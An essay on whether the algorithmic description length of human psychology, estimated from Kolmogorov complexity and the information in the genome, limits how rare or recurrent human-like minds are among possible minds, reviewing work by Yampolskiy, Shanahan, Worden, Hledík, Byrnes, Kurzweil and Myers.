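# Does the description length of human psychology limit the range of possible minds?

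## What does it mean to measure a mind by the length of its description?

Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed this measure independently in the 1960s. They worked with strings of zeros and ones, but a string can encode a photograph, a genome or software, and some philosophers and computer scientists think software could in principle reproduce a mind. If so, a human mind has a description length, which is the number of bits in the shortest specification from which somebody could rebuild it, given a fixed way of reading specifications.

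One can argue in two opposite directions about what such a number would imply about other minds, in particular how many could resemble ours and how likely they are to arise.

The rarity inference is that human-like minds are rare among possible minds because they take a long description to specify. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible specifications, so a mind that takes very many bits to specify has a vast number of alternatives, and a process that did not start from humans would have little chance of ending up near them. A page on LessWrong, a forum for essays on rationality and AI, gives a version of this argument without counting bits. According to the page, humans occupy a "tiny dot" among the possible minds, and the emotions, senses and language that any two people take for granted in each other result from our ancestors' environment, so nobody should expect them of a random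 alien or AI.

The recurrence inference is that if human psychology has a short description, human-like minds have a good chance of arising again. It borrows from a theorem that when a universal computer runs random programs, the strings with the shortest programs come out most often (the weighting behind this is the universal prior). Applying the theorem to minds is a large step. *A Computable Piece of Uncomputable Art whose Expansion May Explain the Universe* (2021) asks how relevant it can be even to natural phenomena in general, since it covers only systems that can run any program.

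The two inferences are logically compatible, because one concerns long descriptions and the other short ones. But both assume that how often a kind of mind occurs depends on the length of its description, and neither includes a standard for what counts as long.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops when run on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A universal computer is one that can run any program. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A loop can print this string, and apart from a small fixed length for the loop, the program only has to contain the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. By contrast, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible records of 10,000 coin tosses have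 a complexity below 9,990 bits, so for nearly all of them the shortest program is about as long as the record itself.

Something that looks complex can have a short description. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) considers a sender who wants to transmit the first ten billion digits of pi. The digits appear with equal frequency and in no evident order, so a code based on their frequencies needs over 33 billion bits. But a program that contains a formula for pi and the number of digits wanted is tiny. Similarly, the apparent intricacy of human behaviour is weak evidence about how long the shortest specification of a human mind would be.

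Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, explains it as the number of bits needed to send x to a friend who already has y. Suppose y is a record of a million coin tosses and x is the same record backwards. K(x) is about a million bits, but K(x|y) is only the length of an instruction to reverse the input. The shortest description of x and y together has length K(y) plus K(x|y), up to a logarithmic term.

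Description length depends on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two reference machines there is a constant c such that |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every string x. To see why, suppose we have the shortest program for x on machine 2. Adding a translator that lets machine 1 run machine 2's programs turns it into a program for x on machine 1. This increases its length only by the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. Swapping the machines gives the inequality in the other direction.

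The constant c becomes negligible as strings grow, which theorists usually find reassuring, but a human mind is a single object of fixed size. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that c can be arbitrarily large in practice, which matters most for short strings, and Grünwald and Vitányi accept that a bare statement of the form "K(a) = b" does not mean much. One can design a universal computer that outputs a complete human mind whenever its program begins with a 1, and otherwise ignores the first bit and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. On this machine the human mind has a complexity of one bit. The theorem still holds, but c is now about as large as the mind's description on an ordinary machine.

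So a figure for the description length of human psychology is useful only if the reference machine does not already contain human psychology, or a good part of it. The natural remedy is to pick a machine with very little in it. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) mentions a universal machine with only 22 instructions. We can't choose the machine for a genome, though, because living cells read genomes, and a cell is not a small machine.

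Even once the machine is chosen, nobody can compute K in general. Upper bounds are easy to find, because any program that outputs x shows that K(x) is at most the length of that program. An ordinary compressor such as gzip gives a bound for any file. With unlimited time, one could run all programs side by side, starting with the shortest, and record the shortest that has output x so far. That record would eventually be correct, but nobody could tell when, because a shorter program might still be running and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever stop.

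Shen proves that no program can compute K for every string, using an argument based on the old puzzle about the smallest number that one cannot define in twelve words. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that goes through strings until it finds one with a complexity above some threshold m, and outputs that string. The second program would contain the first, whose length is fixed, and the number m, which takes only about log m bits. For a large enough m, the second program would be much shorter than m bits, but it would output a string that no program shorter than m bits can output, which is a contradiction.

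Lower bounds on complexity are hard to prove even for individual strings. Any sound formal theory, such as standard set theory, has a limit above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. Shen roughly estimates that this limit is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices. A sequence of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity far above that, but such a theory cannot prove it for any particular sequence.

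This affects the two inferences differently. A single short specification of human psychology would be enough to start the recurrence inference. To start the rarity inference, we have to show that no short specification exists, and we can't do that by producing a long one. Knowing how an object came about can support a lower bound on its description length. We are confident that the coin-toss record is incompressible, for example, because we know that coins produced it. To make a similar case for a long human description, we would need to argue that chance settled a great many details of our psychology independently of one another.

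There is one empty program, two programs of one bit, four of two bits, and so on up to 2^n programs of n bits. That makes 2^(n+1) − 1 programs of at most n bits, or fifteen when n = 3. Since a program outputs at most one thing, fewer than 2^(n+1) objects have a complexity of n or less. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about minds of up to a trillion bits starts from this count. The count gives an upper limit on the number of minds as simple as ours, but it does not estimate how many of the programs are minds, or how often evolution or anything else would arrive at one of them.

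### The space of possible minds

The other half of the subject is the idea of a space that contains all minds, which goes back to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, "The structure of the space of possible minds". The science writer Ball (2022) quotes it at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman pointed out that adults differ from infants, humans from chimpanzees and mice, and all of these from machines, and that two identical computers can behave very differently if they run different programs. He wanted to give up the idea of a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected the space to have many discontinuities and extremes rather than form a smooth scale, and he proposed to map it by classifying what different systems can and cannot do.

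Yampolskiy lists fifteen properties by which Sloman divided the space of possible minds. They include whether a system works serially or in parallel, whether it can model others, whether it can put off a goal, and whether it is aware of itself. Only one of the fifteen, the complexity of its stored instructions, resembles a description length. This is a reason to doubt that a single number could locate a mind in that space. Two minds with specifications of equal length may have almost nothing in common.

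The cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan uses Sloman's phrase in *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018). His space holds the animals of this planet, any extraterrestrial intelligence, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) maps this space on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick sits in the corner where both are low. The region of high capacity for consciousness and very low human-likeness is empty, and Shanahan calls it the void of inscrutability. He argues that our concept of consciousness does not apply to an entity whose behaviour makes no sense to us at all. He admits that the diagram is philosophically problematic and that its purpose is rhetorical. He also notes in passing that complexity would need a third axis, along which an inscrutable entity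 might be very far from the brick.

Human-likeness and complexity are thus different quantities, and K measures only complexity. AISB's *Minds talk synopsis* (2026), from a British learned society for AI research, recommends mapping the properties of mind without giving the human kind priority. K gives it none, provided the reference machine has no human content. The theory's nearest measure of likeness to us is conditional complexity. One could call a mind human-like to the extent that its description gets shorter when a human specification is supplied and not counted in the length. This proposal is imperfect, because "a human mind with every preference reversed" is a short description once the human specification is given, yet few people would call the result human-like.

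Yampolskiy connects the space of minds to the mathematics by treating minds as programs. Every program is a string of bits, and every string of bits is a number, so each mind has its own number. One could in principle list the minds by going through the whole numbers in order, checking whether each encodes a mind, and keeping those that do. He suggests applying Kolmogorov complexity to the strings on the list.

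The identification rests on several assumptions. The main one, which Yampolskiy states, is that materialism is true and accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are therefore possible. This inference assumes that a computer can simulate whatever physical processes matter to a mind. He also grants that a string by itself is not a mind, since something has to run it and it needs a real or simulated environment to act in. The approach also assumes that a mind can be described separately from its body, which not everybody accepts. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, cites Anil Seth, who ties all experience to our nature as self-sustaining living machines, and Jaan Aru and colleagues, who question whether consciousness can be separated from the organisation of living systems. If they are right, a human mind could still have a description length, but the description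 would have to include much of the body and would therefore be longer.

Checking whether a number encodes a mind is a different problem. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This holds even for simple properties. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* works through the example of programs that add one to their input, which no algorithm can reliably identify. Yampolskiy proposes stopping the check after a fixed time, which makes the listing possible but misses any mind that takes longer to detect. People may still recognise a particular program as a mind, but no general procedure can determine what share of the 2^(n+1) programs are minds.

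The number of possible minds also depends on what counts as a different mind. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by imagining one with a favourite number, then a copy whose favourite number is one higher, and so on. The proof is valid, but every mind in the series has the same psychology. Each one's description is the original specification plus the few bits needed to write down its number. Counting programs therefore always greatly overstates how much the minds vary.

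### Three readings of "human psychology"

So far "a human mind" has stood for at least three things, and their description lengths differ. It can mean the species-typical design, which is the mental architecture that normally developing humans share, including the standard senses, emotions and capacity for language. It can mean the mind of one adult, including its memories. Or it can mean behaviour, which is what a person would do in each situation, regardless of what happens inside them.

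A toy device shows how much these can differ. Suppose it records every coin toss it reads and, when asked, reports the number of heads. Its design might take 1,000 bits to specify. After a million tosses, a full specification of the device takes about 1,001,000 bits, because the stored record is incompressible. A simpler device that kept only a running total, which takes 20 bits, would always give the same answers. If the simpler design also takes about 1,000 bits, then the first device's behaviour after the million tosses can be described in about 1,020 bits.

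The same relations hold for people, to the extent that minds can be identified with programs. The description length of an adult's mind is at most that of the design plus K(adult|design), the extra bits that experience and chance have contributed. Yampolskiy gives the example of identical twins, who have the same blueprint but distinct minds. The description length of the adult's behaviour is at most slightly greater than that of the mind, because running the adult's program through every situation in some bounded range would generate all the responses. Shen proves the general rule that computing something from x can add no more than a constant to the complexity of x. No such limit holds in the other direction, because many different programs can give the same responses.

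The two inferences mean different things on different readings. If the long description is of one adult, an independent process may well never duplicate that adult, but species with our emotions and our kind of memory could still be common. To judge whether they are, we need the length of the design. On the behavioural reading, we have to count every program that would act as we do, including those with architectures nothing like ours.

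Shanahan describes a case of this last sort. Conversational agents built on large language models behave in a very human-like way on the surface, but their underlying workings are, in his words, "radically exotic". Their makers trained them on an enormous quantity of human writing, so they are not an independent recurrence of human behaviour. They show that human-like conversation has a manageable description when the human text is not counted in its length. Yampolskiy's proposed test for a copied mind also examines behaviour. The original questions the copy about passwords, preferences and recent dreams, and the copy passes if it answers everything correctly. Something with quite different internal workings could also pass.

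Other animals are the obvious source of evidence about which parts of our design are likely to recur, but how a resemblance arose matters as much as how extensive it is. Similar features may have evolved independently in separate lineages (convergence) or been inherited from a common ancestor (homology). Conditional complexity does not distinguish the two, because in either case specifying the feature in one species shortens the description of it in the other. Only the family tree can show whether the feature arose twice, which would be some evidence that it is easy to evolve, or arose once and was inherited by both species.

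## How much information does the genome carry for building a human brain?

Humans and chimpanzees develop different brains mainly because they inherit different DNA. If we leave out the information in the egg cell that reads this DNA, the size of the human genome gives a first estimate of the description length of the species-typical brain design. But most of the genome does not concern the brain, and much of it may do nothing.

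### From base pairs to bits

DNA is a chain of units called bases, which come in four kinds. Specifying one of four takes 2 bits, and one copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Some published totals are about twice as large because they include the copies inherited from both parents. Dynomight (2025), in *How Much Information is in DNA?*, gets 12.12 billion bits for a woman and 11.94 billion for a man, whose Y chromosome is shorter than a second X. The second copy adds little to a description because it is nearly identical to the first, so the figures below are for one copy unless otherwise noted.

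The best DNA compressors save about 25%, which brings one copy of the genome down to 4.65 billion bits. Other programs save more than 99% by storing a standard human genome once and recording only how each person's DNA differs from it. In the terms of the previous section, they measure the conditional complexity of one person's genome given a typical one. This leaves out everything that people have in common, which is what we want to measure here. So the information in one person's DNA ranges from under 120 million bits to 12 billion, depending on the definition.

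Compression also does not separate DNA that does something from DNA that doesn't, so biologists compare species instead. Mutations occur all over the genome, so if a stretch has changed less than expected over millions of years, selection has probably been removing the changes. Such a stretch is called constrained. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome to be under Selective Constraint Using GERP++* compared our genome with those of 33 other mammals and found that about 7% of it was constrained. Comparing all mammals misses DNA that acquired its function recently, so Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared more and less closely related pairs of species. They found that closely related pairs shared more constrained DNA outside the genes than distantly related pairs did.

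Later work suggests that some functional DNA is even more recent. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* found regulatory elements (DNA that controls when genes are active) that are constrained only in primates. Data from 141,456 people also showed signs of selection against mutations in these elements. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) put the share of the human genome under detectable selection at less than 15%.

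At 2 bits per base, 8.2% of the genome is about 510 million bits (64 megabytes), and 15% is 930 million. We shouldn't subtract another 25% for compression, because repeated sequences make up half or more of the genome and much of that repetition probably lies outside the constrained part.

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, count constrained bases to get a figure of at least 49 megabytes, enough for about 80 English books, and then argue that this crude method is unreliable. Their main example is the NK model, a simulation of evolution that Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. A population starts with a single random genome, and beneficial mutations spread through it until no single change would be an improvement. Selection then acts against every mutation, so the count covers the whole genome. If the genome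 has 5 million sites and the effect of each depends on all the others, evolution stops after only about 17 beneficial mutations. The count gives 10 million bits, even though nearly all of the sequence is left over from the random starting genome.

So the information that selection has put into a genome can be much smaller than the information needed to write the genome out. The description length is the larger quantity, since anybody rebuilding the organism would need the random part too. A population with a different random start would have ended up with a different genome. If the human genome is even partly like this, some of its length records historical accidents. The rarity inference depends on such accidents, but they support it only if they affect our psychology, and many of them may just be different ways of building the same brain.

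Hledík and colleagues add two corrections, one that lowers the estimate and one that raises it. Constrained DNA probably holds less than 2 bits per base, because several sequences can often do the same job. For example, some changes to a gene leave its protein unaltered. But DNA under no detectable selection may hold a lot of information in total. In one of their simulations, 1,000 sites each carried only 0.088 bits, but together they shifted a trait far from the value expected by chance.

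Dynomight proposes a better target: the shortest DNA that would still produce a person with the same appearance and capacities. He guesses that one could remove between 75% and 98% of the genome, though he says nobody really knows. His published range of 60 to 750 megabytes counts the 2 bits per base twice. The corrected range is 30 to 375 megabytes for both copies of the genome.

The brain's share is even harder to estimate, because most genes that are active in the brain also do work elsewhere. A high estimate could assign all of the selected DNA to the brain. A low estimate could assign a tenth, a fraction that Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, uses purely as an illustration in a related calculation. If 8.2% of the genome holds one bit per base and a tenth of that concerns the brain, the total is 25 million bits. If 15% holds two bits per base and all of it concerns the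 brain, the total is 930 million bits. The range is therefore roughly 3 to 120 megabytes, and it is this wide mostly because we don't know what the DNA does.

### How fast selection can add information

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, estimated how quickly natural selection adds information to the genome. He measured genetic information by how unlikely the genome would be to arise by chance, and showed that it accumulates in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces an older one. With the load he took as standard, the rate is about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that some 10⁸ bits had accumulated in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian, which implies around 350 million generations.

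Worden first derived a similar limit in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring and two survive, one in every N/2 offspring survives. Choosing one of N/2 equally likely alternatives gives log₂(N/2) bits, so the limit is one bit per generation for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. Worden counts only information that appears in observable traits. By this measure, a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. Because the brain shares the total with the immune system and the rest of the body, he expects it to gain less than one bit per generation.

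In 1999 the physicist David MacKay got a far higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. In his model a genome consists of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles and then the less fit half dies. Fitness varies between individuals by something like √G, so removing the bottom half raises the average by roughly that much. Sex then shuffles the good bits into new combinations, which restores the variation. With this shuffling, a genome of 10⁸ bits could gain about 10,000 bits per generation, compared with at most about one without it.

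Worden calls MacKay's additive model of fitness absurd. He argues that fitness is more like a product than a sum, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works. I think this objection is weaker than he suggests, because survival in MacKay's model depends only on how individuals rank, and multiplying equal positive factors gives the same ranking as adding equal amounts. The objection is stronger when a factor can be zero, because a single failure then makes the whole product zero. That may well be true of assembling a new mechanism, but adjusting an existing one is different. Hledík and colleagues note that many traits depend on large numbers of gene variants with small effects.

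Their own result is more general than any of these. They define information by how much selection changes the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what mutation and chance alone would produce. For example, selection adds 2n bits if it fixes n bases that would otherwise be random. They prove that the gain per generation is at most kNC, where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies, and k is 2 when selection acts on both parents. This limit is N times as high as the early ones.

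The early limits were stricter because Kimura and Worden treated evolution as deterministic. When strong selection drives a variant through a population in a few generations, most of that selection only speeds up the spread, which doesn't change the final outcome. Weak selection makes a variant only slightly more likely to spread, but the same total amount of selection adds far more information this way. Populations can therefore approach the higher limit only when selection at each site is weak. For humans, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, which allows 600 bits per generation. A million generations could then add 6 × 10⁸ bits, or a tenth of the genome. They think this is unlikely, since some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier changes.

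We can apply all four results to the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. At 25 years per generation, that is 240,000 generations.

| Work | Main assumption | Bits per generation | Bits since the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | Gene variants replace one another at a standard cost in fitness | 0.29 | 70,000 |
| Worden | The number of offspring sets the limit, and the brain gets only part of it | Under 1, for the brain | Under 240,000, for the brain |
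| Hledík and colleagues | Weak selection acts on very many sites | 600 | 144 million |
| MacKay | Small effects add up and sex reshuffles them | 10,000 | No useful limit, as a 10⁸-bit genome would approach its maximum well before the end |

Comparisons of the human and chimpanzee genomes suggest that the high figures are far from what happened. UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025) gives the usual figure of 99% similarity between the two species. That leaves about 31 million differing bases, of which roughly half, or 15.5 million, changed on our side. Even if selection had chosen all 15.5 million, at 2 bits each they would amount to 31 million bits, and many of them must have spread by chance. Counting insertions and deletions lowers the similarity to about 96%, but a single insertion or deletion can affect many bases. Some of the changes matter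 more to the brain than their number suggests. UCSF describes work on human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that have changed ten times faster than expected since the split, and links them to brain development.

Worden also uses his limit to estimate the total design information in a brain. Animals with complex brains have existed for about 100 million generations. If their brains gained a tenth of a bit in each generation, no animal brain contains more than about 10 million bits. This widens the range for the human brain to between 10 million and a billion bits. However, Worden's measure counts traits rather than DNA, and his figure could be lower for that reason alone.

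He concludes that at most a few percent of our brain's design evolved after the brain began growing rapidly 2 million years ago. His paper equates this period with 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. At 25 years per generation, the period spans 80,000 generations, still under a tenth of one percent of the total. The conclusion therefore depends less on the exact speed limit than on the assumption that evolution did not add information to our ancestors' brains much faster than to the brains of other animals.

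Worden's attempt to extend this to language is less convincing. Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues proposed that language arose through a single rapid change less than 200,000 years ago. He calculates that in a population of about 10,000, the chance of 24 suitable bits appearing together in one individual is one in 2,000. But 200,000 years contain 8,000 generations, and if each had provided a new chance, we should expect a change of that size to have happened. At 40 bits, the chance over the whole period falls to about one in 16,000. The calculation therefore makes a large, sudden redesign very unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

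Selection must also keep information from decaying as mutations accumulate. According to an old argument, the number of functional sites can't exceed about one divided by the mutation rate. At a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per base, the limit is 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes, which is the ceiling Yudkowsky proposed. But in an addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he reports that selection maintained far more information in a simulation by Wei Dai, and that the amount grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that held generally, the entire genome could be meaningful. Hledík and colleagues cite a derivation by Chris Watkins with the same scaling, for large populations under weak selection. They also find that for typical populations the theoretical capacity is well above the size of the genome, though interactions between genes may reduce it. The 25-megabyte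 ceiling is therefore not a safe upper bound. It is also less than half of the 64 megabytes in the share of the genome that Rands and colleagues estimate is constrained.

### Fitting a brain through the genome

Even the whole genome holds far less information than a full description of the brain's wiring would require. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares about 10⁹ bits in the human genome with at least 10¹⁵ bits for a list of the connections among the cortex's 10¹⁰ neurons. By contrast, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold 200 million bits, far more than needed for a table of every possible connection between its 302 neurons, which has only about 90,000 entries.

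So the human genome must contain rules for making cortical connections rather than a list of them. A short rule can generate a very large network. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Wiring generated by such rules has a short description however intricate it looks, just as the digits of pi do. If some connections form by chance during growth, they lengthen the description of that individual brain but not of its design.

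It is less obvious that short rules can produce a network that does something useful from birth. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with artificial neural networks, which store what they have learned as numerical connection strengths called weights. They gave each neuron in a large network a binary label, then trained a much smaller network to predict the weight between two neurons from their labels. The small network represents the genome, and the large one represents the brain.

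They first trained the large network on its task for several steps, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. Next they reset the large network to the weights the small one predicted and repeated the cycle. At the end they measured how well the large network performed with the predicted weights and no further training, which they call innate performance.

The large network, with about 600,000 parameters, recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy after ordinary training. When a small network with 322 times fewer parameters predicted its initial weights, the large network was 94% accurate before training. At 1,038-fold compression, initial accuracy was still 79%, compared with 10% for guessing. Shuffling the predicted weights reduced initial accuracy to chance, so the small network must have captured more than their overall distribution.

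A harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories, used a network with 1.4 million weights. At 92-fold compression, its innate accuracy was 76%, against 89% after full training. For the video game BeamRider, innate performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression, and Space Invaders gave similar results. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal learns to run, the team reports excellent innate performance at only 4.9-fold compression, with a modest decline beyond that.

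Compression sometimes also improved what the networks learned. Cheetahs with uncompressed networks often found odd ways to move forward, such as sliding on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster to a 50% increase in gravity. The weights for photographs also gave a useful start on reading house numbers, even though the small network contained 92 times fewer parameters. The weights for handwritten digits gave no such advantage in recognising clothes. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that recognising digits is too simple to require general knowledge about images.

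These results make it plausible that a short genome could specify a working brain, but they fall well short of demonstrating it. The best compression was a few thousandfold, whereas the gap for the human cortex is about a millionfold. The tasks are also far narrower than what a human infant does. Each round passed learned weights back into the artificial genome, which biological evolution cannot do, so although the method shows that compact specifications exist for these networks, it doesn't show that evolution would find them.

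### Where the brain's share goes

If the genome contains rules rather than connections, the length of the description depends on how many different rules the brain needs. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two systems that would need very different numbers of rules. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, starts with little knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, controls innate reactions and drives. It also sends the learning subsystem the reward signals that determine what it learns to do.

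*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) supports this division with evidence from single cells. Several teams have classified neurons across the entire mouse brain by which genes are active in them, and found thousands of distinct types. The variety is greatest deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Many neuroscientists had expected to find the most variety in the cortex, because it is the seat of higher cognition, and one earlier estimate gave it as many as 1,000 types. But the cortex and the other learning regions mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations.

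Chen and Macosko also argue that as the learning subsystem gets larger, its number of neurons rises much faster than its number of cell types, whereas in the steering subsystem the number of types rises faster. They explain this with the example of swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and in time with breathing, so that food does not enter the airway. A circuit for swallowing is of little use for thirst or fear, so each innate behaviour needs its own cells.

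On this view, a bigger cortex requires very few extra bits. The human cortex has doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about 6 million years, mainly because the cells that produce cortical neurons divide more. This is like raising the number in the program that prints a string of ones. It would explain how our brains could change so much within Worden's limit.

The cell counts are good evidence that the learning regions are repetitive, but they don't measure information. A new cell type might need only a new combination of existing genetic switches, while a learning rule that uses a few cell types could still take many bits to specify. The most detailed counts also come from mice. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone defends Byrnes's theory but says that its details are far from validated, including its account of how innate drives come to respond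 to learned ideas such as a colleague's respect. Chen and Macosko's interpretation is not fully independent of Byrnes's work, since they credit him with inspiring it.

If the division is right, much of what is specific to a species should lie in its drives. Marblestone suggests that squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems reward different things, while their learning subsystems have largely the same structure. Most of a description of human psychology might then cover what people innately want and fear, with comparatively little needed for general intelligence.

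Even that list may not be very long. Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that reasonably comprehensive pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for the human hypothalamus would be a few thousand lines long. A typical entry might be that an animal close to starvation should feel less pain and find food more rewarding. He reasons that about 25,000 genes have to build the whole brain and body, so no single part can be hopelessly complicated. At 40 characters per line and 8 bits per character, 3,000 lines would take about a million bits before compression.

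A map of the hypothalamus gives a smaller number. In 2019 a team led by the anatomist Larry Swanson divided it into 65 regions on each side and found 7,982 of the 16,770 possible connections between them. Recording which connections exist takes at most 16,770 bits. But the map omits most of the important detail, because one region can contain a dozen groups of neurons that have unrelated functions and communicate through different chemicals.

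Byrnes's figure has a similar gap. A line of pseudocode that makes food more rewarding is short only because it leaves out how to detect hunger, what counts as food and how a reward alters the rest of the brain. A million bits would be enough if the reader already had working parts for all of these, but otherwise the description would have to include them.

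## Does the size of the genome limit the complexity of the mind?

In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that a program to simulate the human brain could be fairly short, because the genome that specifies the brain is short. He estimated that the genome contains 800 million bytes, that compression reduces this to 50 million, and that half of those specify the brain. He equated these 25 million bytes to about a million lines of code.

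He had made a similar argument in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, an earlier reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. There he put the useful part of the genome at 23 million bytes and remarked that Microsoft Word was larger. He thought so small a genome could produce so many connections because it specifies processes that begin at random and then organise themselves as the person encounters the world.

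Kurzweil described his compression of the genome to 50 million bytes as lossless, which can't be right, because the best DNA compressors reduce the size by only about a quarter. But 50 million bytes is a reasonable figure for the functional part of the genome, since it is close to the 64 megabytes of DNA that selection appears to have preserved.

Such arguments rely on the rule that computing something from x adds little to the complexity of x. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give it in a form that counts the procedure f separately: K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is a constant. For a brain, x is the genome and f is the process of development. But development has other inputs too, so the full version is:

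K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(development) + K(surroundings) + K(chance events) + c

A short genome guarantees a short description of the brain only if the other terms are small. Most objections to Kurzweil amount to the claim that one of these terms is large.

### Kurzweil, Myers and Microsoft Word

The biologist P. Z. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called Kurzweil's premise "utterly false". He argued that the genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings, and that the brain takes shape as the cells interact. He therefore described the genome as the data and the organism's development as the program. One example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to control how cells multiply. Biologists could not deduce its function from its sequence and had to do experiments to learn how it affects other proteins.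 Myers expected the same of every protein in the brain.

This is a good argument against anyone who hopes to work out how the brain functions by reading DNA, but it has little to do with description length. The shortest program for a brain could take a very long time to run and be very hard to understand. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. He only wanted to rebut the idea that a brain would take trillions of lines of code, and to claim that the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment.

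Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of a process in which later interactions keep adding information. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip does not show that all the software for it must be simple, but that software comes from outside the chip. The transistor count still limits the complexity of the chip itself, which is closer to what Kurzweil was claiming about the brain.

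The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), objected that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also doubted Kurzweil's claim that the brain mostly repeats a few modules billions of times, since each copy has its own connections to other regions and to the body. If Novella is right, we could never examine the brain's design without any of its experience. We can still keep the terms of the inequality separate, because light and speech count as surroundings whenever they have their effect.

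In 2025, a blogger who writes as Malmesbury made the comparison with Microsoft Word again, arguing that a human is simpler. Word took up 2.1 gigabytes, while both copies of the human genome take up 1.55 gigabytes, and the tenth of it that selection maintains takes up 155 megabytes. Malmesbury guessed that your brain is not among the five most complex objects in the room. More broadly, Malmesbury argued that evolution can maintain only a limited amount of information, so it produces designs that take very little information to specify. Each human kidney, for instance, contains a million copies of the same filter.

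The comparison fails as a ranking because file sizes give only upper bounds on complexity, and the object with the lower upper bound isn't necessarily simpler. Word's developers also have little reason to keep it small. Myers had rejected an earlier version of the comparison in *The genome is not a computer program* (2008), and the software developer he was answering gave Word's size as 12 megabytes. Going by these two figures, Word grew about 175-fold in 17 years, and it surely did not become 175 times more complex. The programmers of the shooting game .kkrieger did try to save space, and they fit detailed textures and a full soundtrack into less than 100 kilobytes. A version of Word by people like that might be much smaller than the human genome. The only part of Malmesbury's claim that still holds is the upper bound on a human's complexity, if the genome really provides one.

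### The machinery that reads DNA

Malmesbury also used Tetris as an example. It fits in a 6.5-kilobyte file, so its complexity should be at most 6.5 kilobytes. One reader objected that the file does nothing without a console to run it. If we leave out the console, we could use a machine that already contains Tetris and prints it from an empty file, and the game would have a complexity of zero. This is the same trick as the machine that outputs a human mind from a single bit. A genome also needs something to read it, and an alien who received only the sequence would not know how to build a person.

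The objection is correct. For a genome, the reference machine is a cell, including the enzymes that copy and translate DNA and the chemistry that folds proteins. We can either add the length of the cell's description to the length of the genome or show that the cell contains nothing specific to humans.

Including the machine adds little to the description length of Tetris. Another reader estimated that a stripped-down version of the game needs only one or two thousand logic gates, with a circuit diagram of at most 10 kilobytes. Nobody has a comparable figure for a cell, but one participant in the debate guessed that rewriting an organism in the programming language C would probably add no more than 1 to 10 megabytes, reasoning that simulating an organism in full detail would take far too much computing power but not a very long program. Some of the machinery is already in the total, because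 the genome includes the genes for the enzymes that read it.

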